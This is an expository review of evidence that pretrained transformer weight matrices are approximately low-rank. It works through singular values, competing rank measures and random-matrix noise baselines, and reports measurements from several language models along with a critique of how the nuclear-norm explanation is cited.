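# Low-rank structure in pretrained transformer weights: the evidence, intrinsic dimension, and the nuclear norm as an explanation

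## Background: weight matrices, singular values and the claim under examination

A transformer is a neural network that processes text, images or sound as a sequence of vectors. It stores almost everything it learns in training in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Researchers often describe these matrices as approximately low-rank, meaning that a small number of directions is enough to reproduce each one accurately. If this is right, most of the memory that large models occupy is unnecessary, and training has some built-in bias towards simple solutions. But researchers dispute both the description and its usual explanation, that training implicitly minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

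### The matrices in a transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which has 512 numbers in the base model. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each of which updates them. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

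The attention part uses four weight matrices. The query matrix maps each token's vector to a shorter vector, its query. The key matrix and the value matrix do the same to produce a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair, and a function named softmax turns all the scores for one query into positive weights that sum to one. The output for a token is the average of all the values under those weights. A token "attends to" the tokens that get large weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and k for the length of a key, the whole computation is

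softmax(Q Kᵀ / √k) V

Vaswani and colleagues ran eight of these computations, which they called heads, in parallel, each with its own 512 by 64 query, key and value matrices. The fourth matrix, the output matrix, combines the eight results for a token, 512 numbers in all, into one vector. Researchers often treat the eight query matrices, placed side by side, as a single 512 by 512 matrix, and do the same for the keys and values.

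The feed-forward part has two matrices, an up-projection and a down-projection. The up-projection widens each vector from 512 numbers to 2048, a nonlinear function sets the negative entries to zero, and the down-projection brings the vector back to 512. These two matrices hold two thirds of the weights in a block that has one attention part. Some newer models add a gate-projection, whose output multiplies that of the up-projection entry by entry. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, examined the spectra of all these kinds of matrix in three pretrained models, among them Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4096 entries. Llama's query matrix is 4096 by 4096, but its key and value matrices are not square because several heads share one set of keys and values.

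### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The numbers in these matrices come from two stages of training. Pretraining starts from random values and adjusts every weight in many small steps to make the model better at predicting missing or upcoming tokens in a very large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a smaller dataset for a particular job, such as summarising conversations or turning questions into database queries.

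Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, so every new task produces another full-sized model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem. Its largest example, GPT-3, has 175 billion weights, and a company that fine-tunes it this way for a hundred tasks has to store a hundred copies.

W₀ denotes a pretrained matrix and ΔW the change that fine-tuning makes to it, called the fine-tuning update, so the fine-tuned matrix is W₀ + ΔW. The ranks of W₀ and ΔW need not be closely related. If W₀ is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and fine-tuning changes a single entry, then ΔW has rank one, the lowest possible for a non-zero matrix, while W₀ has the highest rank possible for its size. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from failing to distinguish W₀ from ΔW.

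### Singular values and the two norms

Any matrix W with m rows and n columns has a singular value decomposition,

W = U S Vᵀ

Here U and V are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. S is zero except on its diagonal, which holds the non-negative singular values s1 ≥ s2 ≥ .... Multiplying a vector by W therefore rotates or reflects it, scales it along each axis, then rotates or reflects it again. For each singular value si, W maps the unit vector vi, the i-th column of V, to si times ui, the i-th column of U. W maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths s1, s2 and so on.

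The same decomposition also writes W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = s1 u1 v1ᵀ + s2 u2 v2ᵀ + ...

Each piece has rank one, and the rank of W is the number of pieces with a non-zero singular value.

Two measures of a matrix's size can be computed directly from its singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values because rotations leave the norm unchanged. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, s1, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

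For example, the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values √45, about 6.71, and √5, about 2.24. The squares of its entries and the squares of its singular values both add up to 50, so its Frobenius norm is √50, about 7.07. Its spectral norm is the larger singular value, about 6.71.

### The best low-rank approximation

Keeping the r largest terms of the sum above and dropping the rest gives the closest approximation to W of rank at most r. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, trace this result to Schmidt in 1907 and to Eckart and Young in 1936, after whom it is usually named. The squared error in the Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values, and the error in the spectral norm is the largest dropped value, s(r+1). Mirsky showed in 1960 that the same truncated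 matrix is also best under every other norm that rotations leave unchanged.

Truncation gives the best rank-r approximation to W in the spectral norm because its error is s(r+1), and no matrix B of rank r can have a smaller error. The vectors v1, ..., v(r+1) span r+1 dimensions and B has rank r, so B sends some unit vector x in that span to zero. Then (W − B)x = Wx, which has length at least s(r+1) because x is a combination of the top r+1 right singular vectors of W. The spectral norm of W − B is therefore at least s(r+1).

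In the 2 by 2 example, the best rank-one approximation has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The squared errors of its four entries add up to 5, the square of the dropped singular value. The approximation keeps 45 of the 50 units of squared norm, or 90 percent, but its distance from the original is √5, about 32 percent of the original's norm of √50. Both figures correctly describe the same approximation, but a paper that reports the 90 percent will sound a good deal more optimistic than one that reports the 32 percent error.

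The Eckart-Young theorem identifies the best low-rank approximation of any matrix, including one full of noise, so it is no evidence that trained weights are low-rank. For a large random matrix, even the best low-rank approximation is very poor. Staats and colleagues compare trained weights with the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes the distribution of such a matrix's singular values. For a random n by n matrix whose entries have mean zero and standard deviation σ, the largest singular value under this law is near 2σ√n, while the total squared norm is about σ²n². The squares of the top eight singular values therefore add up to at most about 32/n of the total, or 0.8 percent at n = 4096. A trained matrix is approximately low-rank to the extent that its leading singular values account for much more than that.

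Exact rank is of little use here. With probability one, a random matrix has no singular value of exactly zero, and thousands of noisy training steps are unlikely to produce one. This is why the word "approximately" matters in every version of the claim.

### What low rank would save

Storing an m by n matrix takes mn numbers. A matrix of rank r is the product of an m by r matrix and an r by n matrix, so storing the two thin factors takes r(m + n) numbers. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix:

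- In full: 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers.
- At rank 8: 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix of rank 8 can be stored as two thin factors that together have 256 times fewer entries. At two bytes per entry, storage falls from 34 megabytes to 0.13. Multiplying a vector by the matrix also takes 256 times less arithmetic, provided the computer multiplies by one factor and then the other without forming the full matrix. For an n by n matrix of rank r, both savings are a factor of n/(2r), so they disappear at r = n/2. For n = 4096 that is rank 2048, and at rank 3000 the factored form takes more memory and arithmetic than the full matrix.

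Rank 8 is a realistic choice for the fine-tuning update ΔW rather than for the pretrained matrix W₀. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 as a typical dimension and uses rank 8 for the update. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the same r(m + n) count for the update. Both build on LoRA, the method of Hu and colleagues, which freezes W₀ and trains only the two thin factors of ΔW. LoRA saves more memory during training than the count suggests, because the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every number it trains, and here it trains only the factors.

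LoRA reduces the storage needed for each adapted model but leaves the original model as large as it was. Hu and colleagues report that for GPT-3, with rank 4 on the query and value matrices, the file for one adapted model falls from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models then take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, and 350 of those gigabytes are the original model. Balzano and colleagues point out that the sum W₀ + ΔW "may still be full rank" however low the rank of ΔW is. Shrinking the original model in the same way would require W₀ itself to be close to low-rank, which is a much stronger condition.

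### The claim

Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the claim in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, which studies a single attention layer whose key matrix K and query matrix Q are trained separately. They prove, under conditions on the data and the starting point, that gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) implicitly minimises the nuclear norm of KQᵀ. They note that the nuclear norm is a convex relaxation of rank, which makes it easier to optimise, so minimising it encourages a low-rank product. They write that their result is consistent with empirical evidence that "pre-trained transformer weights tend to be low-rank".

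They cite three works from 2020 for that evidence. Aghajanyan and colleagues study the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning, which is roughly the smallest number of trainable parameters needed to adapt a pretrained model to a task. The other two works introduced Linformer and Performers, which reduce the computation needed for attention over long texts. None of the three is mainly about the singular values of weight matrices.

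Other papers make claims similar to that of Sheen and colleagues. *Data-free Weight Compress and Denoise for Large Language Models* (2024) calls it a long-held belief that transformer weight matrices are not full-rank. Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) write in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* that several empirical studies have found attention projections approximately low-rank, and they pair this with theoretical work that links weight decay on the query and key matrices to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) restates the theorem of Sheen and colleagues. *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights* (2024) offers more direct support. It tracks a small language model through pretraining and reports that low-rank structure appears very early in its weight matrices, though at least one feed-forward down-projection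 never developed it.

Other papers treat the opposite as equally well known. Hu and colleagues write that the weight matrices of neural networks "typically have full-rank". *An Empirical Investigation of Matrix Factorization Methods for Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) assumes that pretrained weight matrices are near full-rank and uses this to explain why compressing them reduces accuracy. Staats and colleagues cite Yu and Wu, who found that the feature matrices of transformers (the vectors that flow through the model) are often low-rank while the weight matrices are not.

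Some of this disagreement may be verbal. A matrix can be full-rank in the strict sense, with all 4096 of its singular values non-zero, while a few hundred of them account for nearly all its size. But not all of the disagreement is verbal. Boncoraglio and colleagues list LoRA among the evidence for low-rank attention weights, although the LoRA paper, by Hu and colleagues, starts from full-rank weights and proposes low rank only for the update. Similarly, Sheen and colleagues cite the study by Aghajanyan and colleagues for low-rank weights, although it inspired Hu and colleagues to hypothesize low-rank changes to weights that are not low-rank.

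The claim therefore bundles three questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Are the weights of pretrained transformers low-rank? This is a matter of measurement. It calls for the singular values of real models, a comparison with random matrices of the same shape, and a test of how much worse a model gets when the small singular values go.
2. Does the low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning show that they are? This is mostly a matter of logic, since intrinsic dimension concerns the step from a pretrained model to a fine-tuned one, and the identity-matrix example shows that a tiny step can start from a matrix of any rank.
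3. Does nuclear-norm minimisation cause it? Here the theorem has to survive the move from one idealised layer to a deep network that trains on next-token prediction with a different optimiser. It also concerns only the product of the key and query matrices. Even if it carried over perfectly, it would say nothing about the feed-forward matrices, where most of the weights are.

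## Which matrix, and which measure of rank

Testing whether a transformer's weights are low-rank requires choosing a matrix to decompose and a way to summarize its singular values as one number. Papers differ on both choices, often without comment, and these choices alone can determine whether the same model is described as low-rank or nearly full-rank.

### Six objects that go by the same description

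Researchers have described at least six kinds of matrix in or around a transformer as low-rank. The table lists them for the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, which has vectors with 512 entries and eight heads that are each 64 wide. Activations are the vectors that flow through the model. Logits are the scores, one per vocabulary token, that the model turns into next-token probabilities.

| Object | Shape | Fixed after training? | Highest possible rank |
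|---|---|---|---|
| A single weight matrix, such as the query matrix of all eight heads | 512 × 512 | Yes | 512 |
| Combined key-query matrix of one head | 512 × 512 | Yes | 64 |
| Fine-tuning update to a 512 × 512 weight matrix | 512 × 512 | Yes | 512, or the chosen rank under LoRA |
| Attention map of one head on a text of n tokens | n × n | No | n |
| Activations at one point in the model, for N tokens | N × 512 | No | 512 |
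| Next-token logits for N prompts | N × vocabulary size | No | 512 |

Attention maps, activations and logits are computed from an input, so their rank depends on the input as well as on the weights. Suppose a text repeats one token n times and the model has no information about positions. All n queries are then identical, so the attention map has n identical rows and rank one, whatever the weights are.

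### The combined key-query matrix is low-rank by design

A head's score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of a query and a key, so the query and key matrices affect the score only through their product, the combined key-query matrix. In the base model this is a 512 by 64 matrix times a 64 by 512 matrix, so whether the head is random or trained, the product's rank is at most 64, an eighth of the maximum for a 512 by 512 matrix.

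Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, treat this limit as a defect. They argue that narrow heads require longer token vectors than would otherwise be needed, and propose making each head as wide as the input sequence is long, regardless of the number of heads. *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) gives an example of a natural score that a narrow head cannot compute, the plain dot product of two token vectors. This score corresponds to the identity matrix, which has full rank. In that paper's experiments, multi-head attention could not solve regression problems posed in its input unless the heads were nearly as wide as the input vectors.

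The same limit applies to each head's combined value-output matrix, which is the product of its value matrix and its own slice of the output matrix (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024, *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*). It does not apply to combinations of heads. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) combines the weights of selected heads from Llama-2-7b, and with 80 heads the combination is full-rank. Cutting it to rank 256 did not reduce performance on the paper's tasks.

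So a report that a head's combined matrix has low rank is uninformative unless it gives the head width. A rank well below 64 could be evidence about training if the head allows a rank of 64.

### Attention maps: what Linformer and Performers show

Linformer and Performers, which Sheen and colleagues cite for low-rank weights, both address how quickly the computation for attention grows with text length. The attention map of a text with n tokens has n² entries, so doubling the length quadruples the computation.

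Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Linformer*, computed the singular values of the attention maps, not the weights, of two pretrained RoBERTa language models with 12 and 24 layers. They used n = 512 and averaged over 10,000 sentences. A small share of the singular values made up most of their total, more so in the higher layers.

Their paper also contains a theorem under the heading that self-attention is low-rank. The theorem covers any query, key and value matrices, including random ones, so it cannot be evidence about what training does. It is also weaker than its heading, because it shows only that for any column w of the value vectors, some matrix of rank about log n sends w to nearly the same place as the attention map P does. For a single w, the rank-one matrix (Pw)wᵀ/‖w‖² does this exactly. The proof uses a random projection to 5 ln(n)/(ε² − ε³) dimensions for a relative error of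 ε. At n = 512 and an error of 10 percent, that is about 3,470 dimensions, nearly seven times n. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) acknowledges that Linformer works in practice but calls the assumptions behind its theory "very restrictive".

Linformer's practical result is better evidence, but about attention maps rather than weights. Linformer adds two learned matrices that compress the keys and values of all n tokens into k rows. Wang, Li and colleagues trained these models from scratch. With k = 128 and n = 512, the models averaged 91.75 percent on four text-classification tasks, against 92.25 for the standard RoBERTa-base, so these tasks evidently do not need unrestricted attention maps. Linformer's query, key and value weight matrices keep their full size.

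Attention maps are not always compressible either. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis in which compressibility depends on the inputs. Input vectors that span few directions, as those of time series tend to, produce attention maps that are close to low-rank. Inputs that span many directions, which the paper associates with text and images, produce maps that are hard to compress. This result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that self-attention is low-rank, even if RoBERTa's maps have uneven singular values at 512 tokens.

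Performers are a still odder citation. Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, start from an identity for the exponential in softmax. For any query q and key k,

exp(q·k) = average over ω of exp(ω·q − ‖q‖²/2) × exp(ω·k − ‖k‖²/2)

where ω is a random vector with independent standard normal entries. Drawing m such vectors turns every query and every key into m positive numbers. The n by n table of exponentials is then approximately an n by m matrix times an m by n matrix, and the model can multiply the second of these by the values first, without ever forming the n by n table.

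The approximating table has rank at most m, but this follows from a fact about the exponential function that holds for every q and k, not from any property of trained weights. Choromanski and colleagues describe their target as full-rank attention and list "low-rankness" among the assumptions they do not rely on. They also criticise Linformer for its "large mean squared error". Neither paper supports the sentence for which Sheen and colleagues cite it.

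### Activations: low-rank features from high-rank weights

*Compressing Transformers* (Yu and Wu, 2023) bases its contrast between low-rank activations and high-rank weights on DeiT-B, an image classifier with 12 transformer blocks, run on the ImageNet validation images. Yu and Wu examined two layers in each block, the one that computes queries, keys and values and the feed-forward up-projection. They measured the share of directions needed to hold 90 percent of the energy, meaning the squared singular values for weights and the variance for activations. The output activations needed a smaller share than either the weights or the input activations.

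A layer's output is Wx, so if the inputs x vary mostly along a few directions, the outputs do too, even when W is the identity, which has full rank. Low-dimensional outputs therefore don't imply that W has low rank, although a low-rank W always produces them.

Yu and Wu used this to compress the model. They find the top k directions of variation in a layer's outputs, stack them as the columns of a matrix U, and replace W with U Uᵀ W. This rank-k replacement preserves what W does to the inputs that occur but is less accurate on others, and it is not the best rank-k approximation of W. Using 2,000 unlabelled images, they removed a third of DeiT-B's parameters and lost 0.23 percent in accuracy. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also reports high-rank weights and low-rank features in current large language models.

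How low-rank the activations are depends on their location in the model. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected ten million vectors each from the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream (the running vector that each block updates) in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. By the entropy measure defined below, attention outputs used about 60 percent of the available dimensions, while the other two used about 90 percent.

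They also tested how many directions the model's predictions depend on. Deleting the attention output makes the predictions worse, and restoring its strongest 39.1 percent of directions reversed more than 99 percent of that damage. The same recovery took 95.3 percent of directions for the feed-forward output and 96.9 percent for the residual stream. Sixty percent of 4096 is still about 2,450 directions, so even the most compressible activations are far above rank 8.

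In this case the low rank of the activations does come partly from a weight matrix. Wang, Ge and colleagues split the variance of the attention output along each direction into a part from the head outputs and a part from the output matrix. The output matrix shrinks some directions much more than others, which accounts for most of the drop in variance among the weak directions.

### Logits

A language model computes its next-token logits by multiplying its last hidden vector by one fixed matrix. This architecture also limits the rank of the table of logits for any number of prompts to the number of entries in that vector, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

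Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built a bigger table whose low rank does not follow from that limit. Each row is a prompt, each column pairs a possible continuation with a possible next token, and each entry is the model's logit for that token after the prompt and continuation. They used up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. For the open model OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value fell roughly as i^(−0.536).

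If the exponent is above one half, the sum of the squared singular values stays finite as the table grows, so a fixed rank achieves any given relative accuracy however many prompts the table contains. If it is below one half, the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the table. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374, so the structure comes from training.

But 0.536 is barely above the threshold. If the power law held exactly, capturing 90 percent of the squared norm would take a rank of more than ten trillion for an infinite table, and about 2,600 for a table with 10,000 singular values. A second test by Golowich and colleagues is more favourable to low rank. They compared the next-token probabilities from a truncated table with the model's own, and the discrepancy fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500. This is a finding about the model's behaviour, since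 their method deliberately ignores the weights.

### Six measures and one example

Once a researcher has chosen a matrix, its singular values s1 ≥ s2 ≥ ... still have to become a number. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compares five measures that are softer than exact rank, and work on weight decay adds a sixth, the pseudo-rank. They rest on two kinds of share:

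pi = si² / (s1² + s2² + ...), the share of the energy in direction i

qi = si / (s1 + s2 + ...), the share of the plain sum

Suppose a 100 by 100 matrix has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine singular values of 1. The singular values sum to 109 and their squares to 199.

- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least 0.01 s1. The cut-off here is 0.1, so the count is 100.
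- The pseudo-rank is the smallest k for which s1 + ... + sk is at least 95 percent of the whole sum, divided by the number of singular values. Reaching 95 percent of 109 takes the 10 and ninety-four of the 1s, so the pseudo-rank is 95 percent.
- The effective rank is exp(−Σ qi ln qi), the exponential of the entropy of the shares qi. It comes to about 88.
- The 90 percent energy rank is the smallest k for which p1 + ... + pk is at least 0.9. Reaching 90 percent of 199 takes the 100 and eighty of the 1s, so it is 81.
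- The participation ratio is 1/Σ pi². Here it is 199²/10,099, or about 3.9.
- The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, which equals 1/p1. Here it is 199/100, or about 2.

The same matrix has a "rank" of 100 or of 2, and both calculations are right. Altaf explains the spread with a family of measures named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi:

Rα = (Σ pi^α)^(1/(1−α))

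At α = 0 every non-zero share contributes 1 to the sum, so R0 is the ordinary rank, and the threshold count is a version of it that ignores tiny values. At α = 2 the formula gives the participation ratio. As α goes to infinity, the largest share dominates the sum and the formula tends to 1/p1, the stable rank. A higher α gives more weight to the strongest directions, and for any matrix Rα never increases as α rises.

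The effective rank and the energy rank are close to this family but outside it. The effective rank uses entropy, which corresponds to α = 1, but applies it to the plain shares qi. Using the energy shares pi in the same formula lowers the example's value from 88 to about 20. A paper that doesn't specify whether it squared the singular values would therefore leave the effective rank in this example ambiguous by a factor of more than four.

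A matrix with a stable rank of 2 can be far from every rank-2 matrix. The best rank-2 approximation of the example keeps the 10 and one of the 1s, which leaves an error of √98, about 70 percent of the matrix's Frobenius norm of √199. Reducing the error to 10 percent takes rank 99. Stable rank depends only on the largest singular value and the sum of the squared singular values, so it doesn't show how the rest of that sum is divided. The energy rank does bound the approximation error, but only loosely, as the earlier 2 by 2 example showed.

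*Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) shows that stable rank never exceeds rank and changes little under small perturbations, which makes it popular. Unlike ordinary rank, though, it can rise when a column is deleted. For a diagonal matrix with one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 1, deleting the column that holds the 10 raises the stable rank from about 2 to 99. Multiplying by an invertible matrix, which leaves ordinary rank unchanged, can push stable rank to its maximum or minimum. So the stable ranks of a key matrix and a query matrix don't bound the stable rank of their product, whereas the ordinary rank of a product is at most the smaller of the two ranks.

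A low stable rank alone doesn't show that a matrix will compress well. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) finds low stable ranks for the queries, keys and values in every layer of Llama 70B, and builds a low-rank compression scheme on that finding. The scheme may well work, but the example above has a similarly low stable rank and hardly compresses at all.

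The names of these measures are used inconsistently. Ipsen and Saibaba point out that stable rank is also called "effective rank" and "numerical rank". *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "effective rank" for the number of singular values above 0.01 in the covariance matrix of the activations, and reports 57 to 63 out of 4096 for a Llama model. This is about 1.5 percent, far below the 60 percent that Wang, Ge and colleagues found for attention outputs, but the gap may partly reflect how the count was made. The activations came from only 200 prompts, and if each prompt supplied one vector, the covariance matrix could have at most 199 non-zero singular values in any model. The cut-off is also absolute, so rescaling the activations would change the count.

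"Intrinsic dimension" also has several meanings. Ipsen and Saibaba define it as the trace of a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, divided by the matrix's spectral norm. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) defines it as the number of principal components needed to reconstruct a feed-forward layer's activations to a cosine similarity of 0.99. Aghajanyan and colleagues use it to mean a number of trainable parameters, which is not determined by the singular values of any one matrix.

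### What noise looks like

No value of these measures is high or low in itself, because a matrix of pure noise also has some large singular values and some small ones. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes them. Take an m by n matrix, with m no larger than n, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Divide each squared singular value by σ²n and call the result λ. As the matrix grows with the ratio γ = m/n held fixed, the histogram of the λ values settles on the curve

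f(λ) = √((b − λ)(λ − a)) / (2πγλ), between a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)²

The entries don't have to be Gaussian. Without the scaling, the singular values range from about σ(√n − √m) to about σ(√n + √m). For a square matrix the lower end is zero, and the histogram of singular values is a quarter of an ellipse, highest near zero and falling to zero at 2σ√n.

The noise baseline for stable rank follows at once. The squared Frobenius norm is about σ²mn and the squared spectral norm about σ²(√m + √n)², so the stable rank is close to

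mn / (√m + √n)²

A random n by n matrix has a stable rank of about n/4, or 1024 for a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so a stable rank of a quarter of full rank in a trained matrix of that shape is not evidence of low-rank structure. The fraction also depends on the matrix's shape. A random 512 by 2048 matrix, the shape of the base transformer's up-projection, has a stable rank of about 228, or 44 percent of full rank.

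The law gives baselines for the other measures in the same way. The table lists these baselines for a large square matrix, scaled to 100 dimensions, next to the worked example.

| Measure | Example: one 10, ninety-nine 1s | Random square matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 100 | 99 |
| Pseudo-rank | 95% | 77% |
| Effective rank | 88 | 80 |
| 90 percent energy rank | 81 | 51 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 50 |
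| Stable rank | 2.0 | 25 |

The example is less concentrated than noise by the threshold count, the pseudo-rank, the effective rank and the energy rank, because its ninety-nine equal singular values make a flatter tail than a random square matrix has. It is far more concentrated than noise by the participation ratio and the stable rank. The table also shows that half the directions of a random square matrix hold about 90 percent of its energy, so the same figure for a trained matrix is little evidence of low-rank structure.

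Altaf estimated noise baselines for the matrix shapes in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The difference between two random initialisations of the model had an average stable rank of 43.6 percent of full rank, and the average for Gaussian noise matrices was 43.4 percent. The baseline ranged from 25 to 53 percent depending on matrix shape. A fine-tuning update to this model had a threshold count of 97 percent of full rank, compared with 99.6 percent for noise, but its stable rank was lower than that of noise by a factor of 4.5.

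A matrix must fall below the baseline to support a claim of special structure, but that alone does not establish the claim. Altaf notes that Gaussian noise is the least structured comparison possible and that pretrained weights fall well below it. He found that the difference between two unrelated trained checkpoints does too.

The right baseline for the combined key-query matrix is a product of two random matrices, whose singular values are more spread out than those of one. If both factors are square, the product's stable rank is about 4n/27, or 15 percent of full rank, compared with 25 percent for a single square random matrix. The pseudo-rank also depends on which dimension it is divided by. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) follows Kobayashi and colleagues in applying it to the combined key-query and value-output matrices. For a head of width 64 in a model of width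 512, dividing by 512 gives at most 12.5 percent, whether or not the head is trained, while dividing by 64 allows anything up to 100 percent.

Activations, by contrast, have a lower effective rank than random data. Ten million random vectors with 4096 independent entries have nearly equal singular values in every direction, so their effective rank is close to 100 percent of the width, compared with 60 and 90 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. An untrained network is a stricter baseline than independent entries. By Kim's measure, a randomly initialised Qwen2.5-3B needed about 91 percent of its feed-forward width.

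## The singular values of pretrained weight matrices

Training starts from random weights, so the singular values of every weight matrix initially follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. Comparing the trained singular values with that law shows how pretraining has changed them.

### A random-looking bulk with outliers

Staats and colleagues made such plots for three language models, BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, fitting the curve to each matrix's shape and variance. Most matrices had a bulk that roughly fitted the curve, plus some outliers beyond its edges. In all three models the query matrices had larger outliers and departed further from the curve than the attention-output matrices, which stayed close to it.

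The singular values also varied with depth. Late in Pythia's pretraining, the value matrix of block 20 had many more large singular values than that of block 2. Staats and colleagues suggest that blocks near the input receive weaker gradients and so learn less.

An outlier shows that training has moved a singular value, but not that the change is useful. To test this, Staats and colleagues ran text through the models and computed the directions along which each layer's input activations vary. They measured the overlap of each right singular vector of the layer's weight matrix as its largest dot product with any of those directions. In a space of 768 dimensions, BERT's width, a random vector would have an overlap of only about 0.12. In BERT's block 10 up-projection, the outliers' singular vectors had overlaps above 0.5, and the overlap dropped sharply inside the bulk. In Llama's query matrix,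 the vectors for a few of the largest singular values had high overlaps. Pythia's attention-output matrix had neither outliers nor overlap in block 10, but in block 15 the vectors for its largest singular values lined up with the activations.

Some outliers were unusually small singular values. These can occur only in non-square matrices, because the bulk of a square random matrix's singular values reaches down to zero. In a random 768 by 3072 matrix, the shape of BERT's up-projection, the smallest singular value is about a third of the largest. Training can push a value below that range, which makes the layer damp one direction of its input relative to the others. BERT's up-projection, both feed-forward matrices in Pythia and several of Llama's non-square matrices had small outliers that overlapped with the activations.

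The fitting method may exaggerate the number of small outliers. The fitted curve uses the variance of the whole matrix, including the energy in the large outliers. If the large outliers held 30 percent of the energy, the remaining noise would have a standard deviation 16 percent smaller than the fitted one. Its lower edge would then also drop by 16 percent, even if training had left no signal in the small singular values. The overlaps with the activations do not depend on the fit, so they are better evidence that the small outliers are real.

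Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so Staats and colleagues could see when these changes happened. After 1,000 updates, the large singular directions of every matrix type already overlapped with the activations. The attention-output matrix of block 10 later lost this overlap, while the overlap of the query, key and value matrices grew. The small outliers of the feed-forward matrices aligned with the activations only late in pretraining.

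*Transforming Rank* (2026) finds a similar division in GPT-2 Medium with a different method. It measures how closely the singular directions of each up-projection align with those of the down-projection that follows, on a scale where unrelated random matrices score 1. The average over 24 blocks was 0.96. Of the 1,024 directions, only about twenty at each end of the spectrum differed strongly from the random baseline, with scores near 5 and 3.

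### Numbers for whole matrices

A histogram doesn't show how much of a matrix the outliers account for. Altaf computed the rank measures for every attention and feed-forward matrix in two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. The table gives the averages over all matrices as percentages of full rank, next to the noise baseline for matrices of the same shapes.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Noise | SmolLM2-360M | Noise |
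|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 97.6 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 99.6 |
| Effective rank | 84.6 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 90.8 |
| 90 percent energy rank | 59.0 | 71.6 | 56.2 | 65.9 |
| Participation ratio | 53.7 | 75.4 | 48.8 | 66.8 |
| Stable rank | 17.8 | 43.6 | 14.0 | 35.4 |

Both models fall below noise on every measure, so pretraining concentrates the singular values. The size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. Qwen's weights are 2 percent below noise by the threshold count, 9 percent by the effective rank and 59 percent by the stable rank. The threshold count also depends on an arbitrary cut-off. Raising the cut-off from a hundredth to a tenth of the largest singular value lowers the count to 85.1 percent for Qwen and 96.4 percent for noise.

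Storing a square matrix as two factors saves space only when the rank is below half of full rank. Qwen's 90 percent energy rank averages 59 percent of full rank, so the two factors would hold 18 percent more numbers than the original matrix.

Averages over all matrices hide large differences between types. Altaf's stable ranks, again as percentages of full rank, are:

| Matrix | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Noise | SmolLM2-360M | Noise |
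|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 5.8 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 25.1 |
| Key | 21.2 | 53.6 | 12.8 | 40.7 |
| Value | 45.3 | 53.5 | 31.2 | 40.7 |
| Attention-output | 7.8 | 25.1 | 8.6 | 25.1 |
| Gate-projection | 7.1 | 49.2 | 8.7 | 38.7 |
| Up-projection | 24.2 | 49.2 | 20.7 | 38.6 |
| Down-projection | 13.5 | 49.3 | 10.6 | 38.7 |

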